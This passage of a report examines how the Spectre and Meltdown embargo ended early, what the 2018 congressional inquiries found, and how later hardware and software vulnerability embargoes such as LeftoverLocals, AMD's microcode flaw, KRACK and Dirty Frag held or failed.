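Google could therefore have confirmed Meltdown and kept the details of Spectre back until 9 January. Its first post did hold back the technical detail and said that Project Zero's full report was still to come, but the report followed the same day. A longer delay might not have worked, because researchers were now examining speculative execution and Fogh's July post had mentioned unfinished work on what became Spectre. The claim that the secret was already lost is convincing for Meltdown, but Google was guessing how soon others would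 find Spectre, and publication made it impossible to learn whether the guess was right.

Intel acted on the same day for much the same stated reason, so this was also not quite the unilateralist's curse. By then the members were choosing between a hurried joint announcement and six days of refusing to comment on an attack that outsiders could already demonstrate.

### How ready the vendors were

The early end affected the vendors very differently. The large cloud companies had nearly finished updating their systems. Microsoft's *Securing Azure customers from CPU vulnerability* (2018) reported that most of Azure already had the update, and the company brought the remaining reboots forward to that afternoon. At Google, Horn had told the chip makers in June that he had not informed other parts of the company, but its incident response team learned of the flaws in July, according to The Verge.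 Google had updated its own systems, though some customers still had to act.

Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, had kept to the timetable. Kirkland (2018), in *Ubuntu Updates for the Meltdown / Spectre Vulnerabilities*, wrote that "essentially every operating system, hardware, and cloud vendor in the world" had agreed to 9 January. Canonical's patches were not due until then, so Ubuntu users had to wait for them while the details were public. When an embargo ends early, most of the risk falls on members that planned to finish just in time.

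Intel would not have finished by the planned date of 9 January either. In a statement carried by Global Security Mag's *Intel Issues Updates to Protect Systems from Security Exploits* (2018), it expected to have issued updates for more than 90% of its processors from the past five years by the end of the following week, a few days after that date.

| Vendor | State of its defences on 3 and 4 January 2018 | Account |
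|---|---|---|
| Google | Own systems updated; latest Android update gave protection; users of Chrome and some cloud services still had to act | Google |
| Microsoft | Most of Azure updated; Windows updates released on 3 January, six days ahead of the monthly release | Microsoft; Flashpoint |
| Amazon | All but a small single-digit percentage of its rented servers protected; customers still had to update their own operating systems | iTnews |
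| Apple | Partial fix in the current macOS; fuller fix in testing | bit-tech |
| Intel | Updates issued for most processors introduced in the past five years | Global Security Mag |
| AMD | Relying on operating-system updates for the one variant it acknowledged | bit-tech |
| Arm | List of affected designs published | iTnews |
| Canonical | Ubuntu patches not available until 9 January | SecurityWeek |
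| Mozilla | Firefox users waiting for the next version | Flashpoint |

These are mostly the vendors' own claims, and updates that were ready did not always work well, as the faulty Windows patches showed. Google had also planned to release the code for Retpoline, a software defence against Spectre, alongside the announcement. It came out a day late, which The Verge blamed partly on the disorderly end of the embargo.

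### Confusion over which chips were affected

On 2 January The Register described a single flaw in Intel's chips, and the next day its readers learned of two flaws that affected different sets of processors. Lendacky's note was about the attacks that page-table isolation blocks, but many readers took it to mean that AMD chips were safe in general. Statements from Intel and AMD on 3 January added to the confusion. Intel stressed that the problem affected the whole industry, while AMD stressed that its own risk was low. Horn had exploits that worked on some processors from both companies. AMD acknowledged only one of the three variants. It said that its different chip design made the risk from the branch-target form of Spectre near zero, and that nobody had demonstrated that attack on its chips.

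The comments under LWN's *Kernel page-table isolation merged* (2018) show that the facts spread slowly. About two and a half hours after the time Google had set, one reader cited Lendacky's patch and wished that "they'd lift the embargo and tell us" whether AMD was vulnerable.

Reporters also disagreed about which chips Meltdown affected. On 4 January bit-tech described it as specific to Intel, but The Verge later noted that it also affected Arm chips. Communications of the ACM eventually reported that it affected most Intel processors, some Arm designs and apparently no AMD processors.

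Many organisations rely on CERT/CC for a neutral account, but it could not clear up the confusion at once. Will Dormann, a CERT/CC analyst, told The Verge that the organisation had learned of the flaws only when the public websites appeared. It first advised replacing the processor. This was technically a complete fix but useless to someone running thousands of machines, and a few days later CERT/CC changed its advice to installing the patches.

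Hansen's reluctance to exempt one vendor permanently also looks wiser in hindsight. Phoronix's *The "What If" Performance Cost To Kernel Page Table Isolation* reports that Lipp, Gruss and Schwarz of the Graz team later found new attacks on AMD processors. They recommended turning on stronger page-table isolation by default for AMD chips, where Lendacky had asked Linux to leave page-table isolation off.

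## What the congressional inquiries and expert testimony found

CERT/CC learned of Spectre and Meltdown from public websites. During 2018, two committees of Congress asked why the companies had not told CERT/CC or the US government sooner. The inquiries established fairly well who had known about the flaws during the embargo. They were less able to judge whether the secrecy was worthwhile, because nobody had collected data on the harm it prevented or caused.

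### The inquiries

Four chairmen of the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its subcommittees signed the letters of 24 January 2018, according to Defense Daily. Their nine questions covered why the companies had imposed an embargo, who had proposed it, and when the companies had informed CERT/CC and US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team. The chairmen also asked whether each company had analysed how the embargo might harm critical infrastructure, such as healthcare and energy, or other technology firms. The last three questions were about the practices each company had followed in deciding on and running the embargo, and the lessons it had learned.

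The chairmen acknowledged that early publication could help attackers, as The Hill's *House Energy and Commerce demands answers on Spectre and Meltdown cyber flaws* reported. But they wrote that the case raised "serious questions" about embargoes in general, according to CyberScoop.

In the Senate, John Thune and Bill Nelson, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wrote to 12 organisations in February, and the committee held a hearing on 11 July. The committee's *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2018) lists five witnesses: Manion, Joyce Kim of Arm, a government cybersecurity adviser and two people from universities. Kim was the only witness from a company that had kept the embargo. Intel, which had declined to appear, said it had been answering the committee's questions since January.

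On 17 July Thune and Greg Walden, the House committee's chairman, sent CERT/CC a joint letter asking whether companies had been given enough time to test updates and the government enough notice. They also worried that vendors had treated available patches as if users had already applied them, which could give people a false sense of security. CERT/CC replied on 26 July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018).

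In January the House Energy and Commerce Committee had doubts about the embargo, but its letters commended the companies for embracing coordinated disclosure. Its *Cybersecurity Strategy Report* (2018), written by majority staff, describes an October white paper that endorsed the practice. The white paper recommended that Congress clarify the law around coordinated disclosure and encourage more organisations to adopt it, but neither recommendation would have required the companies to tell anyone sooner.

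The National Academies workshop of 3 October was a meeting of experts with no power to demand answers. Kocher, who gave the keynote, belonged to the forum that organised it. The National Academies' *Workshop Agenda* lists Audrey Plonk of Intel on the disclosure panel, alongside a speaker from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

### Who did not know

None of the seven companies told US-CERT or CERT/CC about the flaws before 3 January, according to SecurityWeek. Intel wrote that both organisations learned of them from the public disclosure, and that it spoke with US-CERT that day and again on 5 January. These admissions are reliable, since the companies gained nothing by making them.

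The Senate committee asked more companies and found one exception. MeriTalk (2018) quoted Thune as saying that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before 3 January. In the same article, Kim said that Arm had also told the government before publication, though only after telling the manufacturers that use its designs. These statements conflict. Arm may have told an agency other than US-CERT, or Kim may have been thinking of later Spectre variants, since Thune said that several companies had warned the government of new variants more than a month before publication. Thune's account is safer to rely on because he appears to have been summarising the companies' replies, whereas MeriTalk only paraphrased Kim.

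Some Chinese companies knew about the flaws while US-CERT did not. Thune said his committee had confirmed that Huawei learned of them before publication, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. The evidence for Lenovo comes from a man in the audience at the Black Hat security conference in August 2018, who said he was one of the Lenovo employees the companies had contacted. SC Magazine (2018) reported his claim that only about a dozen employees knew, that all were based in the US, and that none had passed anything to the Chinese government. The evidence for Alibaba is weaker, because CyberScoop took it from the Wall Street Journal.

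Nobody produced evidence that these companies informed the Chinese government. At Black Hat, speakers from Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, a Linux company, denied telling the government anything directly. Still, a government that had learned of the flaws would have had good reason to keep quiet. Thune conceded that Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary", and computer makers such as Lenovo had to test updates on their own machines.

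The chip makers also left out Google's incident responders for the first 45 days, apparently by mistake. According to SearchSecurity (2018), Linton, one of those responders, said at Black Hat that the chip makers seemed to believe Google already knew because Project Zero had reported the vulnerabilities. Horn had told them otherwise in June.

Smaller cloud companies, including some that bought plenty of Intel hardware, received no notice while their largest competitors were preparing updates. Community-run operating-system projects were in an even weaker position because most had no business relationship with a chip maker that might have warned them. SearchSecurity reported that one Black Hat speaker recalled having to be "very vocal" to get other commercial Linux firms included, although those firms helped to develop the fixes.

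The House committee was concerned that the embargo had put excluded companies at a disadvantage. But it sent its nine questions only to companies inside the embargo, so the replies contain little about how exclusion affected the others.

### Intel's reasons for telling so few

Intel argued that it did not need to tell US authorities about the flaws because hackers had not exploited them, according to the Reuters report *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*, carried by techpartner.news. Sri Sridharan, who ran a cybersecurity centre at the University of South Florida, told the Senate that the flaws had gone unnoticed for 20 years and that there was no way to track whether anyone had used them. His testimony gives reason to doubt Intel's argument. Waiting for attacks before telling the government also deprives it of time to prepare.

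ITPro's *Intel didn't warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* reports that current and former officials objected to the delay because the flaws might affect national security. An Intel spokeswoman answered that the company had followed guidelines that US-CERT supported. That was a fair reply to the charge of breaking the rules, but it does not settle whether Intel chose well, because existing guidance already allowed vendors to tell governments earlier, according to Manion.

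Intel also told the House that it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but that the leak came first. It had not briefed US-CERT by 3 January, so its warning could have come at most six days before the planned publication, after an embargo of more than seven months. That might have been enough time to prepare a public advisory, but not for power stations or hospitals to install patches, which, as the House committee pointed out, their operators often test for weeks or months first.

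The House committee asked Intel whether it had analysed the harm the embargo might do to critical infrastructure. Intel described its analysis of the flaws, not of the embargo, and argued that the flaws posed little risk to industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and machinery. An attacker must first run code on the target, and many of these systems cannot run downloaded software, have no network connection or run only one program at a time. The argument is sound for such machines, but the committee had also named healthcare, and Intel did not discuss hospitals, which also use many ordinary computers.

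Manion partly supported Intel on the technical risk. He thought the danger was greatest for shared cloud servers and warned operators of safety-critical systems against installing the updates without significant testing. However, operators could not know their risk was low until someone explained the flaws to them. Manion said that many organisations spent considerable effort in January trying to understand the problem, which diverted attention from threats that may have been more urgent.

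Ernie Brickell, a former Intel security researcher, said in the National Academies' *Beyond Spectre* (2019) that administrators never patch some critical systems, because they fear an update will make the system fail. Early notice would have protected those machines only if it had led their operators to isolate them instead.

Intel's strongest argument was that every additional recipient made a leak more likely. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response team, said the same at Black Hat, and Manion agreed, but they differed over how much risk to accept. Manion knew of no premature disclosure by US-CERT or its sister teams in the government and, in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, only a few by organisations CERT/CC had notified. Most of those cases were probably much smaller than Spectre and Meltdown, and Manion could count only leaks that someone had traced. CERT/CC also has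 an interest in vendors using its services. Even so, his was the only evidence from past cases that anyone offered on the point, and it suggests that telling US-CERT would have added little risk.

The Linux firms' experience counts against Intel's other claim, that informing more people would not have sped up the mitigations. Engineers at these firms helped write the fixes once someone had persuaded the chip makers to include them in the embargo, so the original group had left out people who could contribute.

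### Which governments to tell

Senators mostly discussed the failure to inform the US government, which Nelson called "baffling" and "inexcusable". Maggie Hassan suggested requiring companies that sell equipment to the government to report vulnerabilities promptly to the Department of Homeland Security. Some later laws created reporting duties. But Intel, Arm and Microsoft sell to customers around the world, and a company that warned only the US government would have had to explain that choice to other governments.

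Vendors told people in Manion's field that fairness was one reason for not notifying governments in advance. A government may be both a large customer and a regulator, so it can put pressure on a company that leaves it out. It may also want to use a flaw for spying. The agencies that Nelson said should have known included the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones.

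Manion suggested that vendors could inform governments they trusted to keep the embargo and to use the information only for defence. Microsoft already ran a programme that gave qualifying governments advance notice of vulnerabilities, but only five days before publication. Spectre and Meltdown became public six days earlier than planned, so notice on that schedule would have come after the disclosure. Manion also did not know how the programme would resolve conflicts between different sharing agreements.

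Manion reminded the senators that "the Internet doesn't stop at national borders," but he did not think a single global coordinator could handle nearly every case. CERT/CC already exchanges some information with coordinators in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, and he proposed making such a network more formal. National response teams could agree to common restrictions, or a charity or business independent of any one government could do the work. Neither option fully solves the problem, because vendors may refuse to share information with a network that governments control, and an independent body would still have to decide which governments to tell.

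### Manion's and Kocher's verdicts

Overall, Manion called the process "reasonably successful" because Intel, AMD and Arm had cooperated despite being competitors, and because large software and service companies had applied updates that protected many users at once. He thought the vendors had followed current practice but had arguably gone too far in trying to prevent a leak. This made work harder for the people who defend critical infrastructure and public safety.

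He said CERT/CC would have told more vendors and other organisations, and would have accepted a greater chance of early publication. He also thought the companies could have reduced the surprise by informing the US government, and possibly others, sooner. None of this required new rules, only a different balance between secrecy and notice under the existing ones.

He was less optimistic about how long such a secret could last, saying that in his experience a case of this size "was unlikely to survive a lengthy embargo period". He generally advised shorter embargoes for broader cases.

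Manion's two recommendations are consistent, because a larger group cannot keep a secret for as long. But this embargo was long because the mitigations were difficult, and Intel still had updates to issue after seven months. A shorter embargo would have warned more people sooner but left them with fewer defences. Manion did not say how many weeks he would have allowed, so we cannot tell how much protection he would have given up for an earlier warning.

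Kocher judged the process more harshly. In April 2018 he told a security conference that an embargo on hardware flaws "is something we don't know how to do", according to SecureWorld (2018). He said that too many people had been told for the secret to hold, and that press leaks had brought the embargo to a panicked end. He wanted ethicists to help plan for the next case. By October he was describing the affair as "a big, complicated mess" of miscommunication and competing interests.

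So Manion thought the companies had told too few people, and Kocher thought they had told too many. They disagreed partly because Manion saw organisations struggling in January after nobody had warned them, while Kocher had spent months inside the embargo watching the information spread without much control. Both could be right if the companies told the wrong people, or told them in no clear order, and the mistake over Google's incident responders suggests that they did.

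Kocher's explanation for the embargo's early end is only partly convincing, however. The clearest clues came from public Linux patches and AMD's note, which the press then put together. Telling fewer people would have helped only if it had led to fewer visible preparations, and the Linux developers had to work in public anyway.

Calling the embargo "successful" also implies a comparison that no inquiry made. The committees would have needed to estimate what attackers would have done if Project Zero had published at the end of August 2017, then weigh the harm avoided against the harm to people who received no warning. Nobody produced either estimate. The number of protected machines was also unknown. At the hearing, six months after publication, Hassan asked how many government computers still had the flaws. In its January letter, Intel described significant mitigations as "available and in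 place" but did not say how many users had installed them.

The testimony is therefore good evidence that rivals worked together and excluded certain organisations, because people with opposing interests agreed on both points. It offers only informed opinions on whether the embargo did more good than harm, and two of the witnesses disagreed about the embargo's main fault.

### The faulty updates of early 2018

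Many of the first updates caused problems of their own. Manion gave the Senate a partial list, which covered seven.

| Update or system | Effect |
|---|---|
| Intel microcode | Made computers unstable; CyberScoop reported unexpected reboots |
| First Meltdown updates for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 | Let any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the computer |
| Windows updates on some AMD machines | Stopped the machines from starting |
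| Windows updates with some antivirus software | Stopped the antivirus software from working and could affect later security updates |
| Lenovo machines running SUSE, a version of Linux | Could become inoperable |
| Pulse, a program for connecting to private networks, on Windows | Could not connect |
| Dell machines | Behaved unpredictably |

The Windows 7 fault was the most serious for security, because an update meant to protect kernel memory exposed it more directly than Meltdown had. Even updates that worked correctly slowed computers down. Individual users might not notice, but Manion warned that companies with busy servers might have to buy more to restore the lost performance.

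These problems changed the advice experts gave. On 31 January, Intel told the House that every user should install updates as soon as they became available. In July, Manion told the Senate that users should consider carefully whether they needed these particular updates, since individuals might gain little security from them. CISA's *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance* (2018), the US-CERT alert on the flaws, strongly recommended testing each patch before using it.

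The early end of the embargo probably contributed to some of the problems with the first patches. Microsoft released its Windows updates six days ahead of schedule, so it lost any testing it had planned for those days. Intel wrote that it had sped up its release after the leak, and Kocher blamed the faults in the first microcode on the rush.

But six days were less than 3% of the time between Horn's report and the planned publication date. Intel had known of the flaws since June, so the difficulty of the work must have caused most of the pressure on its microcode engineers. The Windows 7 fault seems to have lasted much longer than a week, because CISA's guidance on it directs readers to Microsoft's April updates. Another six days in January would probably not have uncovered it. Manion himself first cited the nature of the flaws and the complicated interactions between processors and operating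 systems, then added lack of time as a cause only "in some cases".

Telling so few companies about the vulnerabilities may have done more damage than the embargo's early end. Several failures appeared only in particular combinations, such as Windows with a certain antivirus program or Lenovo hardware with SUSE. No company could test every combination by itself, and the makers of many affected products could not test for a problem they had not heard of. Telling more of them would have caught some of these faults before release, but it would also have increased the risk of a leak, and the inquiries did not gather the evidence needed to say whether that risk outweighed the benefit.

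## How later hardware embargoes fared and which rules changed

The Spectre and Meltdown embargo ended early, but one case is too few to tell whether such embargoes usually fail or the companies involved in 2017 were unlucky. Kocher said in 2018 that nobody knew how to run an embargo on hardware flaws. Vendors still kept trying because researchers kept finding flaws related to Spectre, dozens of which had been disclosed by September 2026.

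These later embargoes are hard to sort into kept and broken, because the public may learn early that a flaw exists, a fix may appear early, or outsiders may work out the attack. Only the attack is immediately useful to criminals. With Meltdown, all three had come out before the planned date. The table lists what became public early in each case, using dates published by finders and vendors. It includes two software cases, KRACK and Dirty Frag, for comparison.

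| Case | Reported | Public | Length | Main parties | What came out early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRACK (Wi-Fi) | 15 July 2017 | 16 October 2017 | 93 days | Makers of Wi-Fi software and devices; CERT/CC | One vendor's fix, 47 days before publication |
| Foreshadow | 3 January 2018 | 14 August 2018 | 223 days | Intel; operating-system and cloud companies | Nothing known |
| Speculative Store Bypass | February 2018 | 21 May 2018 | About 15 weeks | Intel, AMD, Arm, Google, Microsoft | News that new flaws existed, on 3 May |
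| Microarchitectural Data Sampling | September 2018, by one of several teams | 14 May 2019 | About 8 months | Intel; operating-system and cloud companies | Nothing known |
| Downfall | 24 August 2022 | 8 August 2023 | 349 days | Intel; operating-system and cloud companies | Nothing known |
| Zenbleed | 15 May 2023 | 24 July 2023 | 70 days | Google, AMD | AMD's fix, a few days early |
| LeftoverLocals | 8 September 2023 | 16 January 2024 | 130 days | Seven makers of graphics processors; CERT/CC | One vendor's partial fix, five days early |
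| AMD microcode signatures | 25 September 2024 | 3 February 2025 | 131 days | Google, AMD, PC makers | The flaw's name and a fix, by 21 January |
| Branch Privilege Injection | September 2024 | 13 May 2025 | About 8 months | Intel; operating-system companies | Nothing known |
| VMScape | June 2025 | September 2025 | About 3 months | AMD, Intel, Linux developers | Nothing known |
| Dirty Frag (Linux) | 29 April 2026 | 7 May 2026 | 8 days | Linux maintainers and distributions | A fix, then a working attack, five days before the agreed date |
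| Branch Target Reuse | No date given | September 2026 | No date given | Linux developers, Oracle | Nothing known |

Speculative Store Bypass, the fourth variant of Spectre, shows that an embargo can survive a leak. On 3 May 2018 the German magazine c't reported that Intel was preparing fixes for eight new Spectre-class flaws, but withheld the technical details. The companies still waited until 21 May to announce the flaw, about two weeks after Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline. The leak in January 2018 was more detailed, since an outsider had already shown a working attack before the companies announced Spectre and Meltdown.

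Foreshadow let attackers read data that Intel chips were supposed to protect, including data in a sealed part of memory. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium reported it to Intel on 3 January 2018, the day Meltdown became public. A second team found it independently and reported it 20 days later. Both teams waited until 14 August to publish, which made the embargo one day longer than the one planned for Spectre. The embargo on Downfall, another flaw in Intel chips, lasted almost a year.

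In August 2026, researchers disclosed Spectre attacks on processors from SiFive and T-Head, which use an open design called RISC-V. Both companies had developed mitigations, but Linux developers were still reviewing some of them. Another processor flaw, Branch Target Reuse, was disclosed in September, after Linux developers and Oracle had prepared fixes. Neither embargo is known to have been broken early, but only a few weeks have passed, and such details can take longer to emerge.

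### LeftoverLocals: a secret kept, with fixes missing

Graphics processors (GPUs) do much of the computing for AI models. They contain a small, fast store called local memory, which holds the data a program is working on. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits found that some GPUs did not clear this memory before the next program started. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes how a program of fewer than ten lines can read what the previous one left behind. On a large AMD card, the researchers recovered about 5.5 megabytes each time the program ran, which added up to 181 megabytes for each question a user asked a chatbot on the same machine. That was enough to reconstruct the answer closely.

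Tests on 11 devices from seven manufacturers showed the leak on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. The supply chain was largely horizontal, since each affected manufacturer had to write its own fix and none depended on a rival's work.

This time CERT/CC coordinated the case from the start. It received the report on 8 September 2023, began contacting vendors three days later and set a provisional disclosure date of 11 December. AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the report within a week. The embargo group then grew to include Google, Microsoft and Khronos, the industry body that writes GPU programming standards. On 22 November Trail of Bits moved the date to 16 January 2024 because vendors asked for more time. By its count, vendors had 125 days to test their products and prepare fixes.

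The vulnerability stayed secret throughout the embargo, but some vendors made little use of the time. Apple did not respond until 13 January, three days before the embargo ended, despite repeated attempts to reach it. Intel never replied, though the two Intel GPUs that the researchers tested showed no leak. Qualcomm had a fix for only some devices. On 14 January, Google told the researchers that some GPUs from another manufacturer, Imagination, also leaked. Imagination had already given its customers a fix in December.

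AMD was still investigating mitigations on 1 February, two weeks after the researchers published their attack code. Owners of affected AMD cards therefore had no more protection on the day of publication than in September, though they now knew of the risk. Another extension might have helped them, but it would have kept everyone else uninformed while AMD worked. The researchers had extended the deadline once and then kept to it, which gave the slower vendors a reason to hurry. Apple's reply just before the deadline suggests this pressure had some effect.

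The secret was probably easier to keep than the 2017 one because the repairs attracted less attention. Qualcomm sent new firmware to a public Linux mailing list on 11 January, and no outsider is known to have worked out the flaw from it. Linux developers did not have to redesign a basic part of the system quickly, and cloud companies did not announce mass reboots.

NVIDIA told CERT/CC on 29 September that the flaw did not affect its products. It could have advertised this advantage over AMD during the next 109 days, but there is no sign that it did. AMD's engineer did speak up in a similar position over Meltdown, but his silence would have left AMD's customers with slower machines. NVIDIA had no such reason to speak up, so its silence is less impressive.

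### A PC maker exposes AMD's microcode flaw

Chip makers deliver many mitigations through microcode updates, so a processor has to check that an update is genuine before accepting it. In 2024 Google researchers found a flaw in this check on AMD's first four generations of Zen processors. AMD used a function called CMAC to reduce each update to a short fingerprint, which the processor compared with a signed one. CMAC is safe for this purpose only while its key stays secret, but every affected chip had to contain the key. The researchers examined an old Zen chip and found that AMD had used a sample key printed in a US government standard. AMD had kept using that key for several generations. The researchers could use it to forge updates that the processor accepted as AMD's own.

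An attacker needed administrator control of the machine to exploit the flaw, so most users faced little extra danger. The flaw was more serious for confidential computing, which is supposed to hide a cloud customer's data even from the company that runs the server.

*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a public security mailing list, reproduces Google's advisory, which gives the timetable. Google told AMD about the vulnerability on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent its customers a fix under embargo on 17 December. Google then waited until 3 February 2025 to disclose it, making what it called a one-off exception to its normal disclosure policy. It said the "deep supply chain" made the repair hard to coordinate.

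The vulnerability also leaked through that supply chain. AMD delivers firmware to most owners of its chips through PC makers. As SecurityWeek explained, it sends them a package, and each of them builds and releases its own updates. Every PC maker therefore had an unreleased fix and wrote its own release notes. Asus listed a fix for an "AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability" in the notes for a beta update to some of its motherboards. According to Culafi, in *AMD processor vulnerability inadvertently leaked early*, the update was dated 16 January.

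The notes might have attracted little attention if Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, had not posted a link to them on the same public mailing list on 21 January. In *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, Ormandy (2025) wrote that he was "not thrilled" about the leak, because Linux users did not yet have the fix. He also linked to a forum where people were discussing how to extract the new microcode. Asus removed the mention within a day or so, and AMD confirmed the flaw.

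Ormandy was one of the five people whom Google credited with finding the flaw. By publicising Asus's mistake, he alerted defenders, but also any attacker who had missed it. He said that AMD had been "excruciating to deal with" and that the leak was the first time he had been allowed to see the patch. AMD had reason to share the fix with PC makers such as Asus, which had to distribute it, but it had not shared it with Ormandy, who was well placed to judge whether it worked.

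AMD and Google published on 3 February, 13 days after Ormandy's message. Culafi could not establish which date they had originally planned, so the leak may or may not have made them publish early. Google at first released only an outline and a harmless demonstration, which made the processor's random-number instruction always return four. It withheld the full method and its tools until 5 March, when Solar Designer summarised them for the mailing list. The delay gave cloud customers another 30 days to install updates before anyone could simply copy the attack.

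The AMD case shows that some details of a flaw can stay secret even after its name and the fix have leaked. Staged publication was easier here than it would have been for Spectre, however, because few attackers would have had the administrator access they needed, and those who did would still have had to work out how to do the forgery.

Other firms have made similar mistakes. AMD released its fix for Zenbleed, a flaw in its Zen 2 chips, a few days before the agreed date in July 2023. Jericho's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* describes LogoFAIL, a set of flaws in the firmware that starts a PC. Phoenix Technologies, a firmware supplier, published its advisory on 28 November 2023, eight days early. Phoenix and Asus both later took their pages down, which suggests that neither had broken the embargo on purpose. An embargo can fail because nobody has told one department to delay its usual publication.

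### KRACK and Dirty Frag: fixes in public code

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven, discovered KRACK, a weakness in the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks. Almost every maker of phones, laptops and routers had to respond. OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, released its fix on 30 August, while most other vendors waited until 16 October.

Jericho blames OpenBSD for publishing "without regard to other vendors". Vanhoef is more forgiving in his own account, on his website about KRACK. He told OpenBSD about the flaw on 15 July, before CERT/CC was involved, and at that point expected to publish around the end of August. Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's leader, objected that having to write a fix and then withhold it for a month discouraged volunteers. As a compromise, Vanhoef gave OpenBSD permission to patch quietly. The wider process then took until October,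 which left OpenBSD's fix in public view for nearly seven weeks.

Nobody is known to have worked out KRACK from OpenBSD's patch. Vanhoef still regretted letting the project release it early, because someone could have. He said that OpenBSD would hear of future flaws closer to the end of an embargo. Later notice is the sanction that CERT/CC's guidance leaves to vendors and finders, and Vanhoef applied it to OpenBSD even though the project had kept to his terms.

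The outcome was much worse for Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws that together let an ordinary user take complete control of a computer. Hyunwoo Kim reported them privately to the Linux kernel maintainers on 29 and 30 April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). He also sent his patches to the public mailing list where Linux developers review changes to networking code. The maintainers published a fix for one of the flaws on 5 May.

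Kim gave the details to the private list for Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, only on 7 May. The distributions agreed to keep them secret for five days, until 12 May. Under a further term, included in a copy of Kim's timeline in the forum thread *Dirtyfrag* (flipped, 2026), Kim would also publish if a third party published the exploit first.

The embargo lasted less than a day. Brad Spengler, a security researcher who watches Linux changes closely, had publicly pointed out that the fix of 5 May resembled the one for Copy Fail, another Linux flaw made public at the end of April. An outsider who goes by SiCk followed this up. He writes in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) that he read the change, recognised what it fixed and built a working attack, which he published on 7 May. He knew nothing of Kim's report or the agreed date. He apologised to Kim,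 but also told iTnews, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into" (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*).

Kim then published everything, with the distributions' agreement. At that point the Linux kernel had no fix for the second flaw, and most major distributions had no updates for either flaw. Administrators could switch off the vulnerable components, but this disabled some encrypted network connections and a shared file system. By 11 May Microsoft was seeing a small number of attacks that may have used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail. The fix of 5 May also introduced a new vulnerability. *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026) quotes a message in which Kim estimated that it had been exploitable for about nine days.

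The distributions were trying to protect a secret that was already partly public. One fix had been visible for two days before they heard of the problem, and Kim had posted a patch for the other flaw more than a week earlier. The embargo therefore depended on nobody working out what the patches fixed. In 2017, outsiders took about nine weeks to get from the first KAISER patches to a demonstrated attack, whereas in 2026 they took two days to get from a fix to an attack. The comparison is a little unfair, since Copy Fail had just shown researchers what kind of mistake to look for, and Meltdown required knowledge of how processors work internally. Even so, Sam James, a Gentoo developer replying to SiCk's message, took the episode as a sign of how quickly people now turn fixes into attacks (James (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*).

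SiCk said he had used no AI. Some maintainers already doubt that embargoes are worthwhile for flaws that AI tools can find, because others will find the same flaws.

Kim and the distributions had decided beforehand what would happen if an outsider published. When one did, they could act within hours and had no cause to accuse one another of a breach, which was an improvement on January 2018. The members of the 2017 embargo may have had a similar understanding, but the dispute over Google's conduct suggests some of them interpreted it differently.

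### Patterns by length, number of parties and open code

CERT/CC and Manion both warned that a longer embargo is more likely to fail. The table gives this little support. The longest embargo, on Downfall, held for almost a year, and the shortest collapsed within hours. But parties tend to allow a long embargo when a flaw is obscure and slow to repair, and a short one when the fix is simple or already visible. Foreshadow, Microarchitectural Data Sampling and Downfall also mainly concerned one chip maker, Intel, which encrypts its microcode, so outsiders cannot easily read a fix even after they have it. Manion could therefore still be right that any given embargo becomes riskier with each week that passes.

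The number of parties is also a poor guide to whether an embargo will hold. LeftoverLocals stayed secret among at least ten organisations, while AMD's microcode flaw was in one company's chips and leaked through a customer. Jericho argues that an embargo between two vendors is much more likely to hold than one among twenty, which is plausible because any member can leak. But a better guide is how many members have to release something before the agreed date. Few had to for LeftoverLocals, whereas every PC maker had an AMD fix to prepare, test and list on a website.

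Open-source code is the factor most clearly linked to embargoes ending early. Public Linux changes helped outsiders work out Meltdown and led SiCk directly to Dirty Frag, and OpenBSD's patch put the KRACK embargo at risk. The embargoes on Foreshadow and several later processor flaws held even though they also required changes to Linux, because developers prepared those changes in private and released them on the agreed day. The risk seems to come from working in public during the embargo. Companies with closed code face some of the same risk after they release an update, since researchers routinely compare old and new versions to see what changed.

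These cases can't show how often embargoes fail, because a broken embargo leads to news stories and mailing-list arguments, while a successful one may leave only a line in an advisory. The table also over-represents flaws important enough to have names, whose finders often publish a timeline. Vendors fix many other flaws without any public history, and most of those embargoes presumably held.

Lists of broken embargoes can include some that held and miss some that failed. Jericho counts the embargo on a flaw called Data Bounce as broken because Intel chose not to fix the flaw, but the researchers published on the agreed date. He also mentions a Dell update that may have revealed an AMD flaw early or may just have carried the wrong reference number, and he admits that outsiders cannot always tell. An embargo would also look successful if a participant had secretly passed the flaw to an intelligence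 agency or a criminal group.

The cases show that, as in 2017, rival companies have repeatedly kept serious flaws secret for months, and ordinary publishing of code and firmware has repeatedly exposed them.

### What Linux developers and FIRST changed

Linux developers wrote a procedure for handling embargoed hardware flaws in response to the experience of 2017 and 2018. Under *Embargoed hardware issues*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, a company whose hardware has a flaw contacts a small hardware security team. The team chooses developers who know the relevant part of the kernel, and they work on an encrypted mailing list instead of a public one. This prevents outsiders from seeing the work, as they had with KAISER.

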